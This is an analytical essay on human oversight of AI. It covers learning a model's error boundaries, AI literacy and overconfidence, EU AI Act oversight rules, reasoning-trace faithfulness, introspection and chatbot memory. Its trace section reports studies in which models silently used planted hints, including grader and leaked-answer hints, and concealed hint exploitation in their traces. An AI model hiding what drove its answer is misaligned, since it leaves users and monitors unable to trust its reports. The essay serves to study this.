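People whose test scores *improved* more between the first day and the fifth were more likely to call their effort worthwhile, although improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. A similar link with satisfaction narrowly missed statistical significance. These are correlations, and making adjustments may itself have taught people how AuPair works. Kulesza and colleagues argue against this because people who improved more had also made more adjustments only in the group that had the extra lesson (a correlation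 of 0.39, compared with 0.01 in the other group). With about 30 people in each group, however, a gap of that size between two correlations could easily arise by chance (*p* is about 0.13).

The experiment therefore supports the step from lesson to belief, and leaves open the step from belief to better control.

### Knowing where an AI fails

AuPair's users learned how the system worked. To decide whether to accept an answer, a user needs to know something more specific, which is where the system goes wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this the AI's error boundary. Let *x* be a case, such as a patient's record, and *h*(*x*) the AI's recommendation for it. The error boundary is a function

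$$f : (x, h(x)) \rightarrow \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

that gives "true" when the recommendation is right and "false" when it is wrong. The user's mental model, *m*, is a guess at the same function using only the features of the case that the user can see. When *m* gives "true" and *f* gives "false", the user over-relies on the AI, and in the opposite case the user under-relies on it.

One example is a system that advises doctors on which patients are likely to return to hospital, and that is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who knows this can ignore its advice about those patients and follow it for everyone else, without knowing how the system calculates its predictions.

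Bansal and colleagues used an online game set on an assembly line to test how well people learn to predict when an AI will fail. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes passed by, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers randomly generated the rule for what counted as defective, so players could not judge the objects for themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

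With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. Imagine 100 objects, including 20 small circles and 20 small squares. Marvin is wrong about every small circle, half of which are red, and right about everything else.

| What the player believes | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin is always right | 80 | 20 | $0.00 |
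| Marvin fails on small red circles | 80 | 10 | $1.60 |
| Marvin fails on all small objects | 60 | 0 | $2.40 |
| Marvin fails on small circles | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Marvin is never reliable | 0 | 0 | $0.00 |

A player who always trusts Marvin earns the same amount as one who never does, and a player who knows only that Marvin is 80% accurate overall can do no better. Players lose more with the belief that is too narrow than with the one that is too broad, but only because accepting a wrong answer costs four times as much as accepting a right one earns.

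Real players moved between such beliefs. Bansal and colleagues follow one player whose Marvin failed on small circles. After an expensive mistake, she learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but then made mistakes on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and then worked out that colour was irrelevant. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

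On average, players came closer to the best possible earnings as the game went on. They earned more when one pair of features described Marvin's failures (red squares, for example) than when it took two pairs (red squares and small circles). Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. Players also found it harder to learn stochastic boundaries, where Marvin failed on most but not all objects of a certain kind. The researchers set the boundaries themselves, so the boundaries caused the differences in earnings. Each version of the game had only 25 players, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed some who tried but never worked out the pattern.

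Bansal's game is the best evidence here that an accurate mental model improves oversight, but the researchers designed it so that the other steps in oversight could hardly fail. A check took one click and always gave the right answer, and players learned after every round whether they had chosen well. The tenant has to check his letter himself, and if he sends it without looking up the citation, he may never find out that the citation was wrong.

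A language model's error boundary is also harder to learn than any of Marvin's, because a request can vary in far more ways than an object with a few visible features. Since the model samples its output, it can fail on a request it handled correctly before, and a new version can fail in different places from the old one. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier work had compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people who work with the AI.

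Studies that do not control the boundary between what the AI can and cannot do leave cause and effect unclear. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*, people who won a word-guessing game more often with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities. Understanding the partner may have helped them win, but good players may also have seen more of what it could do.

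### AI literacy and overconfidence with ChatGPT

Most research on chatbot users measures something much broader than whether they know where the model makes errors. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 246 people in the United States worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with help from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Participants had to send at least one prompt for each problem, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. At the end they estimated how many problems they had solved, and rated their own AI literacy in a 31-item questionnaire.

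Participants using ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average but estimated that they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people working without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 over 100 runs, so participants did slightly worse than if they had copied its answers, even though they could have overruled its mistakes. They also overestimated ChatGPT. Before starting, they guessed that it would solve 16.5 problems alone, on average, and afterwards they raised that guess to 17.7.

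Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right, averaging 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from the same participant, the participant would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time (chance is 50%). Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.43. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

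The finding that drew most attention was that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

That goes further than the data. A correlation of 0.21 is small. Someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding would overestimate their score by about 0.8 of a problem more than the average person. The questionnaire also covers critical appraisal and practical use of AI, and neither rating correlated significantly with overestimation. The study didn't teach participants any technical knowledge, so it can't show what teaching it would do. The correlation may exist because some people rate themselves generously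 on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their test score. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so feeling that they had done well may have raised their opinion of their skills.

None of the three self-ratings of AI literacy correlated significantly with how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This result got less attention, but it matters more for user oversight.

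A second study with 452 people replicated the overall pattern. It added a comparison group without AI and paid participants extra for assessing themselves accurately, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the overestimates. But people do not overestimate themselves in every study that involves AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a six-item final test. On average, people underestimated their scores by 0.93 of an item in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group that had an AI assistant and no further intervention. There were no statistically significant differences between the experiment's five groups in prediction error or in how well confidence tracked correctness.

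*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, seems to reach the opposite conclusion from the Aalto team. In a comparison between countries and six further studies, they found that people who know less about AI are typically more willing to use it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities. Their greater willingness did not come from thinking AI more capable or more ethical.

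The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Tully and her colleagues mainly tested what people knew about AI and asked whether they wanted to use it. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how much they thought they knew, and compared their estimated scores with their real ones. People who know little about AI could be eager to use it even if those who claim to know a lot are overconfident about the results they get with it. Tully's result is also mainly a correlation. Willingness to use AI is not a failure of oversight, and someone who avoids AI altogether may be rejecting a lot of useful work.

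### Why questionnaires about literacy say little about oversight

Self-ratings of understanding reflect confidence as well as knowledge. In the AuPair experiment, participants who did not get the extra lesson rated their confidence in their account of the recommender at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 five days later. The later rating was about the same as that of the group that got the extra lesson, but their scores on the comprehension test had not significantly improved. Using the system had made them feel that they understood it. A researcher who relied on the ratings would have wrongly concluded that five days of use taught people as much as the extra lesson did.

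University students also overestimate their ability to use generative AI tools, according to The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?*, which describes a test of generative AI literacy from Monash University in Australia. Students' self-reports have failed to predict how they perform when they work with a chatbot.

A proper test removes this problem, but someone who scores well on it may still not check an answer. According to Aalto University, most participants in the logic studies rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and often they just pasted in the problem and accepted the solution. People can work like this even when they know that ChatGPT makes mistakes, because checking the answer to a logic problem takes about as much effort as solving it.

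Motivation may matter separately from knowledge. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 American undergraduates and found that AI literacy predicted *how* they relied on language models for writing, such as whether they evaluated the output critically or let the model do their thinking. Their beliefs about how useful and enjoyable the models were predicted *how much* they relied on them. If both relationships are causal, a lesson about how models work could improve the way students use them without reducing how often they do so. The survey can't establish causation, since it measured everything at one time and relied largely on students' own reports.

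Hossain also found that a badly designed questionnaire can rank users wrongly. The students who used AI most deliberately and critically scored lowest on the usual outcome scales. Those scales consist largely of statements about achieving things with AI, so a student who writes a good essay with little help from AI gets a low score. The same mistake is easy to make when evaluating a lesson about chatbots. A user who learns to leave certain tasks to other tools may become a better overseer but report getting less out of AI.

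To find out whether knowledge improves oversight, researchers would need to teach a randomly chosen group something true about where a model fails, give everyone a mix of right and wrong answers, and record which ones they accept. None of the studies above does all of this with a language model.

### The assumption in European law

The European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies on the link between understanding and oversight. The original wording of Article 4, in *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), obliged companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

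In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with measures to encourage literacy, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports. The European Parliament and the member states kept a duty but weakened it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to its preamble, a stricter duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller companies in particular. The change took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

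*AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains employers' AI literacy duty, which covers staff who use chatbots but requires no particular course or certificate. The regulator recommends that employers record what training they gave and who attended, and evaluate whether it met its objectives. For a first stage of training, it suggests topics including the history of AI, an overview of the technologies and their general risks. An employer could follow all of this advice without finding out whether staff notice when a chatbot is wrong.

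Article 14 is more specific and applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or in medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design each system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, "duly monitor its operation", interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Under the 2026 changes, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk as part of a regulated product.

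Article 14 covers more of what oversight requires than Article 4, since it includes control over the system as well as knowledge of it. Its weakest part is the requirement on automation bias, because an overseer can be aware of the bias, or have been warned that AI makes mistakes, and still not know which outputs are wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a different objection, that the Act places responsibility mainly on providers and does not adequately address how system design and context of use cause the bias. For example, an overseer with 200 cases to approve in a morning may understand the system's limitations and still have no time to act on them.

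Neither article helps the tenant with his letter, because Article 4 covers people who use AI on an organisation's behalf and Article 14 covers overseers of high-risk systems. A private user of a chat assistant has to learn where it fails from the product, public information or experience.

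## False beliefs about how models reason

Many products display a reasoning trace, and a user can ask any chat assistant to explain a mistake. Traces and explanations can mislead users who are trying to learn where a model fails if they believe that the trace is a complete record of how the model reached its answer, or that the model can examine its own workings and report what went wrong. Some users also believe more broadly that a model thinks much as a person does, or that it is "just autocomplete", and either belief affects how they read everything it writes.

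### The trace as a record of reasoning

A reasoning trace becomes part of the model's input, so it influences the answer that follows, and models that write one first generally give more accurate answers. But the calculations inside each run of the model never appear in the text, and there is no guarantee that the trace includes everything that affected those calculations.

A reasoning trace reads like a person thinking aloud. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares "thinking" models, which developers train to write long traces, with ordinary models on six benchmarks. Roughly 21–55% of the thinking models' responses contained a self-correction, compared with 3–15% of the ordinary models' responses. Roughly 25–85% acknowledged uncertainty, compared with 4–28%. Users of commercial products may see a tidier version, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead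 of the trace, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

Researchers check whether a trace is complete by adding a hint that can change the model's answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model now answers C, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the trace mentions the professor's opinion. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers whose traces mention the hint.

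Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in Chen's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer 10,276 times. An AI judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones. A second method searched each trace for keywords, such as "professor", and a panel of three other models judged the traces that contained none.

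| Planted hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged (AI judge) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

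The two methods' results differ most for the expert. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while the AI judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Many traces therefore probably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as following from something else.

Young also found a faithfulness rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the 39% Chen's team found. Young's study used more explicit hints and a judge with a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the two studies. No single percentage describes how faithful reasoning traces are, but in both studies the traces often left out a hint that had changed the answer.

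According to the AI judge, models least often acknowledged the kinds of hints that resemble things users supply without meaning to. Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant whether she can deduct the cost of her home office, and adds that her accountant thinks so. The assistant agrees, and its trace works through the tax rules without mentioning the accountant. If she believes the trace is complete, she will think she has an independent second opinion. She could learn more about whether the accountant's view influenced the answer by asking again in a new chat without mentioning it.

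Users who never open the trace learn even less. In a rougher check that used only keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87% of the traces but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Incomplete reasoning traces also occur without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time. Thinking models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

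Traces can still help with oversight. If a trace contains the sentence "the grading key expects C", the user has learned something important about the answer. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young reviews, argue that traces can be highly informative for monitoring even when they are not fully faithful. Users therefore have good reason to check an answer when its trace contains a suspicious sentence, but a trace without one is weak evidence that the answer is sound.

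### What readers take from a trace

Even if a trace contained everything relevant, a reader would still have to work out which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took traces that two open models had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had mattered to it. They then showed 80 people a trace with four sentences marked and asked them to pick the only one that had mattered to a later target sentence.

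In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered for producing it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started to write about what to find first instead. Most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model could do without it because the distance was also in the problem itself.

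Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. No participant scored above 48%. People with a scientific background, experience of AI, or more time spent on a question did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time. For traces from the model Qwen-3, the average score was 21%, so readers' intuitions led them to the wrong sentence more often than guessing would have.

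This test is strict because it concerns which sentence affected a later one, whereas a user usually wants to know which facts support the answer. The participants may have understood the arithmetic, but they could not infer from the text how the model had used it. A user who tries to correct an error by changing the step that looks responsible may therefore find that the change has no effect.

Readers also often miss omissions in a model's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a situation in a photograph, with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had put a flaw in some of the reasoning. Readers reported an error in 16% of the unflawed versions, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and 39% of those with a missing step. These rates imply a *d′* of about 1.5 for contradictions,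 1.4 for inventions and 0.75 for missing steps. Reasoning traces are known to leave out hints that the model used, and this kind of omission is a missing step, the type of flaw readers noticed least often.

People who agreed with the AI's verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement makes people less critical, but finding an error could also lead people to disagree. Confident wording cut the odds of a reported error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. That figure includes the clean versions, so readers may have become less willing to report errors in general (a shift in the criterion, *c*) without becoming worse at spotting them.

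Palod and colleagues tested whether showing people a model's reasoning trace makes them accept more wrong answers. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and paid them extra for judging the answers correctly. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. Each group had 25 people. The last two columns are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

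| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the trace accepted more answers than people who saw only the answer, but all of the increase came from right answers. Their *d′*, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was as high as that of people who saw arguments for both sides. These results do not support the paper's conclusions that traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness" and that only the two-sided arguments improved their judgement. With about 100 right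 and 100 wrong answers per group, the gap between the trace and the answer alone could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.1), so the experiment leaves open whether traces help. It gives little reason to think that they increased over-reliance here.

A more worrying result from the same experiment is that when participants said a trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they said it did not help, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Participants' sense that a trace explained the answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, although they often had good reason to reject an answer when they found the trace unconvincing.

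Users may also prefer reasoning formats that make errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, presented reasoning traces in six formats to 50 people. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding planted errors in a plain step-by-step trace. With the preferred formats, they more often reported errors in correct traces, and they showed high trust but little willingness to check.

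An agent's trace includes the actions it took, and a user may judge the result by whether those actions look sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a small study of people supervising an agent that operates a computer, six participants accepted a wrong outcome because the process seemed reasonable. Others found errors by reading the same kind of record. Sensible steps can still lead to a wrong result, such as a booking for the wrong flight, which the user can catch by checking the booking.

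### Asking a model why it made a mistake

Many people ask a chat assistant why it made a mistake, as they would ask a colleague. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, 2026) argues that believing models can explain their reasoning leads people to defer to them, but it offers only anecdotal evidence.

When a user asks a model why it made a mistake, the product adds the question to the conversation, and the model continues the text. The model can write a plausible explanation using only the mistake in the conversation and what it learned from the many examples in its training data of people explaining their own mistakes. Its explanation could also draw on the activations (the lists of numbers for each token in each layer) that it computes as it processes the earlier part of the conversation, and researchers are trying to find out when it does.

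*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment on Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had answered with it. In its next reply, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey repeated the conversation but added a pattern associated with bread to the model's activations just before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional.

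The case supports both sides of the debate about introspection. The explanation changed when only the activations changed, so it depended on something inside the model, not just on the visible text. But the second explanation was false, because Lindsey had supplied the word both times. A user who saw only the chat could not have known it was false.

In another experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt that featured a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt. Adding the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation injects the concept without changing the text. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything they could have inferred it from. Even then, they may have made up the other details in their descriptions.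 Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

Other studies find some accurate self-report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components inside a model that affect whether it reports that someone has altered its activations, and where. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites research in which models described rules they had learned only from examples. It also cites research in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could.

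Critics doubt that such results show a general ability to introspect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open models still often reported that someone had tampered with them. They may have detected something unusual without being able to tell an altered internal state from a strange input. The critics could not run this test on the Claude models in Lindsey's study because outsiders cannot modify those models.

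Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had a model read nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked which one it was. Under the most favourable settings, the model was right 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. But a simple statistical classifier that read the activations was right 99% of the time, and 37% of the time even on an untrained version of the model. Because the alteration is so easy to detect, a model that can locate it may still be unable to report on subtler things, such as how it chose a figure in a budget.

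A model may also fail to report a state that clearly affects it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) induced an internal state associated with pain, which changed a model's behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could learn to name the state perfectly. Without that training, it hardly ever reported the state more often than in comparison trials, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points.

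*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, which seems fair. These experiments mostly involve artificial disturbances and simple reports, so they give users little reason to trust a chat assistant's explanation of why it misread a contract.

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) draws a similar parallel between models and people but cautions against concluding that models think like humans. Someone who expects a model to explain itself accurately because a person could is therefore also mistaken about people.

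This belief does the most damage when a user tries to correct an error. Suppose an agent merges two customer lists and 40 customers are missing from the result. The user asks why, and the agent replies that it removed duplicates, so the user tells it to keep them next time. If the real cause was that a tool returned only the first page of one list, that instruction will not prevent customers from going missing again next month.

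The user can treat the explanation as a guess and test it, much as researchers test a trace. If removing duplicates caused the problem, the missing customers should appear twice in the original lists, and rerunning the task with duplicates allowed should restore them.

Lack recommends going further, by discouraging people from asking models for reasons and having AI literacy training warn against it. That would also discourage some useful questions, such as "Which customers are in the original lists but not in the merged one?" and "Which sentence in the contract supports this?" Both the agent and the user can check the answers against the files, and the model doesn't need to know anything about its own workings to answer. Teaching people to distinguish such questions from "Why did you do that?" would avoid the false belief and let them keep a good way of finding errors.

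### "It thinks like a person" and "it is just autocomplete"

Both descriptions have reasonable support. Models learn from human writing, hold conversations, solve multi-step problems, and write traces full of doubts and corrections. The novice programmers who assumed a hidden mind in the computer had much less reason to do so. In support of the other description, each run of a model does produce a probability for the next token. Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, call language models "'bullshit' machines" because they lack self-awareness and knowledge about the world. The argument relies on the philosophical sense of "bullshit" as speech indifferent to the truth. By this argument, a model cannot even lie, since a liar has to know what is true.

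Either description hinders oversight when it leads users to make false predictions. Someone who thinks a model reasons like a person will expect it to know why it gave an answer, and will expect the sentences that look important in its trace to be the ones that affected the answer. Both expectations are often wrong. Such a user may also take fluent, careful writing as a sign of careful work. To avoid these inferences, Lin recommends describing a model's abilities in terms of specific tasks.

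Predicting the next token well can require working out the answer, because the most probable token after "the total is" depends on the total. If a model could produce only text that sounds right, as the autocomplete view suggests, its answers to hard questions should be little better than guesses. But in Young's study, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale correctly answered 89% of a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had written to resist guessing. The experiments with injected concepts also contradict the view's implication that nothing a model writes about itself depends on its internal states.

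Users who think of a model as autocomplete may under-rely on it by not giving it work that it would do well. They may also be careless about permissions, because a program that only completes sentences sounds harmless. For example, they may approve an agent's access to an email account even though the agent could then send or delete messages.

*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that readers' scores for the logic of an AI's writing depended mainly on whether they already believed that AI can reason. Those who did tended to overestimate its reasoning and were more inclined to criticise arguments by humans. Both groups partly relied on a general belief about machines instead of judging the text itself.

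People's willingness to take a model's advice depends on what kind of mind they attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's, which really came from earlier participants, and could change their own answer. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness, on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and on ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear.

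Participants rated ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, and 57% thought it might be at least somewhat conscious. Those who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale. Those who attributed more experience to it took its advice somewhat less often, which Colombatto and colleagues suggest may be because people see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. They found strong evidence against a positive link between thinking ChatGPT conscious and taking its advice, although people who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general.

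These are correlations. People who have had good results from ChatGPT may both rate it as intelligent and accept its advice, in which case changing their view of its intelligence might not change what they do. But there is some evidence that human-like features themselves have an effect. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that human-like voices, first-person phrases and expressions of empathy make people think a system is more accurate and less risky, even when its facts are no better.

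People can also take advice more often without judging it better. When participants in the population task disagreed with the advice, it was right about half the time. The published averages imply that they switched to it about 60% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, a *d′* of about 0.07. Since they could hardly tell good advice from bad, their beliefs about ChatGPT's intelligence could affect little except how readily they accepted its advice (the criterion). Their accuracy rose only from 62.7% before the advice to 63.1% after it.

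Persuading such users that ChatGPT is less intelligent would probably have made them reject more advice of both kinds. That would help them if the model were unreliable, but hurt them if it is more accurate about populations than they are. The effect may differ for questions that call for sympathy more than facts. Colombatto and colleagues point out that people may care more about a model's capacity for emotion when they ask about relationships or mental health.

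Experiencing errors also seems to make users more cautious in general. Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users and interviewed 12 of them. Users said they became more cautious after noticing false or misleading output, and more trusting when they saw the advantages of using ChatGPT. Over half had encountered oversimplified answers, and 42% had encountered outdated ones. These users could be more specific than being cautious about everything ChatGPT writes, because an outdated answer is a reason to check dates and an oversimplified one is a reason to ask about exceptions.

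## False beliefs about memory, sources and access

A user can correct a chat assistant's mistake even if she can't trust its explanation of the mistake. For example, a teacher might use an assistant to turn marks into grades and find that it gives a 70 a B. She types "At my school, 70 is an A", and the assistant apologises and changes the grade. She can't tell from the apology whether it will grade the next 70 correctly, because that depends on where the product stores her correction.

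### What happens to one sentence

The sentence first becomes contextual memory, and the model's weights stay the same. The product adds the sentence to the conversation and sends it to the model again with every later message in that chat, so the next few grades will probably be right.

Every model has a context window, a maximum length of input, which limits how long a conversation can grow. Large windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for twenty or more academic papers, but a term's worth of pasted essays could fill one. The product then has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. A summary such as "the teacher explained her school's grade boundaries" would leave out the number she gave.

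The product may also save the sentence in external memory. ChatGPT has two settings for this. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories are details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, while the chat history setting lets it use information from past chats. OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because it does not remember every detail of past chats. The teacher stated a rule but never asked ChatGPT to save it, so she is relying on chat history, which is less dependable.

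Since April 2025, ChatGPT has used a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" to select useful information from users' past chats, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. A new version also updates memories as time passes. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that the new version went first to paying users in the United States, with free users to follow.

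A stored note affects an answer only if the product puts it back into the model's input. *Persistent Memory*, Nous Research's documentation for Hermes Agent, describes a simple way to do this. The agent keeps two text files, one for its own notes (up to 2,200 characters) and one about the user (up to 1,375), and the software copies both into the model's standing instructions when a session starts. Together they hold about 1,300 tokens, or little more than a page. The copy doesn't change during the session, so a note saved halfway through isn't added to the standing instructions until the next session.

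Finally, the company may use the sentence for training. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has turned on "Improve the model for everyone". By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business and education customers. Even if it trained on the teacher's sentence, only a later model could learn from it, and that model would also learn from text about many schools where a 70 is not an A.

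Because these stores are separate, deleting information from one can leave it in another. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, and to check archived chats, files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

A correct belief about memory can also become false when the rules change. OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, an early announcement of the feature, that temporary chats would not use memory. By late September 2026, according to a guide from AI Toolbox, a temporary chat could use existing memories unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" before the first message.

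### What users believe about memory

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*. The users saw ChatGPT's memory as detailed, accurate and unforgetting, unlike a person's. Yet most of them were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had stored about them.

Other people expect a chatbot to remember less than it does. In the 40 interviews for *Ghost of the past* (2024), even some frequent users thought that a chatbot's memory covered only the current dialogue, while others thought it could be shared with other users. In the 18 interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some people saw memory as a temporary store for one dialogue, some saw it as an extension of the model's training data, and others said they did not understand it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text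 and adding it to the model's input.)

A third belief is that the model learns from each user. Several people interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) knew that companies could train on their messages, but concluded that they each had a personalised model. Someone who believes this would expect a correction to last, as it would with a human assistant.

These interviews show that the beliefs exist, but the samples are too small to show how common each one is. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) attributes the belief that disclosures stay within one chat to "most users", but cites only one earlier study to support this. Lin cites a study by Jones and colleagues (2025), *Users' Expectations and Practices with Agent Memory*, as evidence that users misunderstand what different layers of memory store and reuse.

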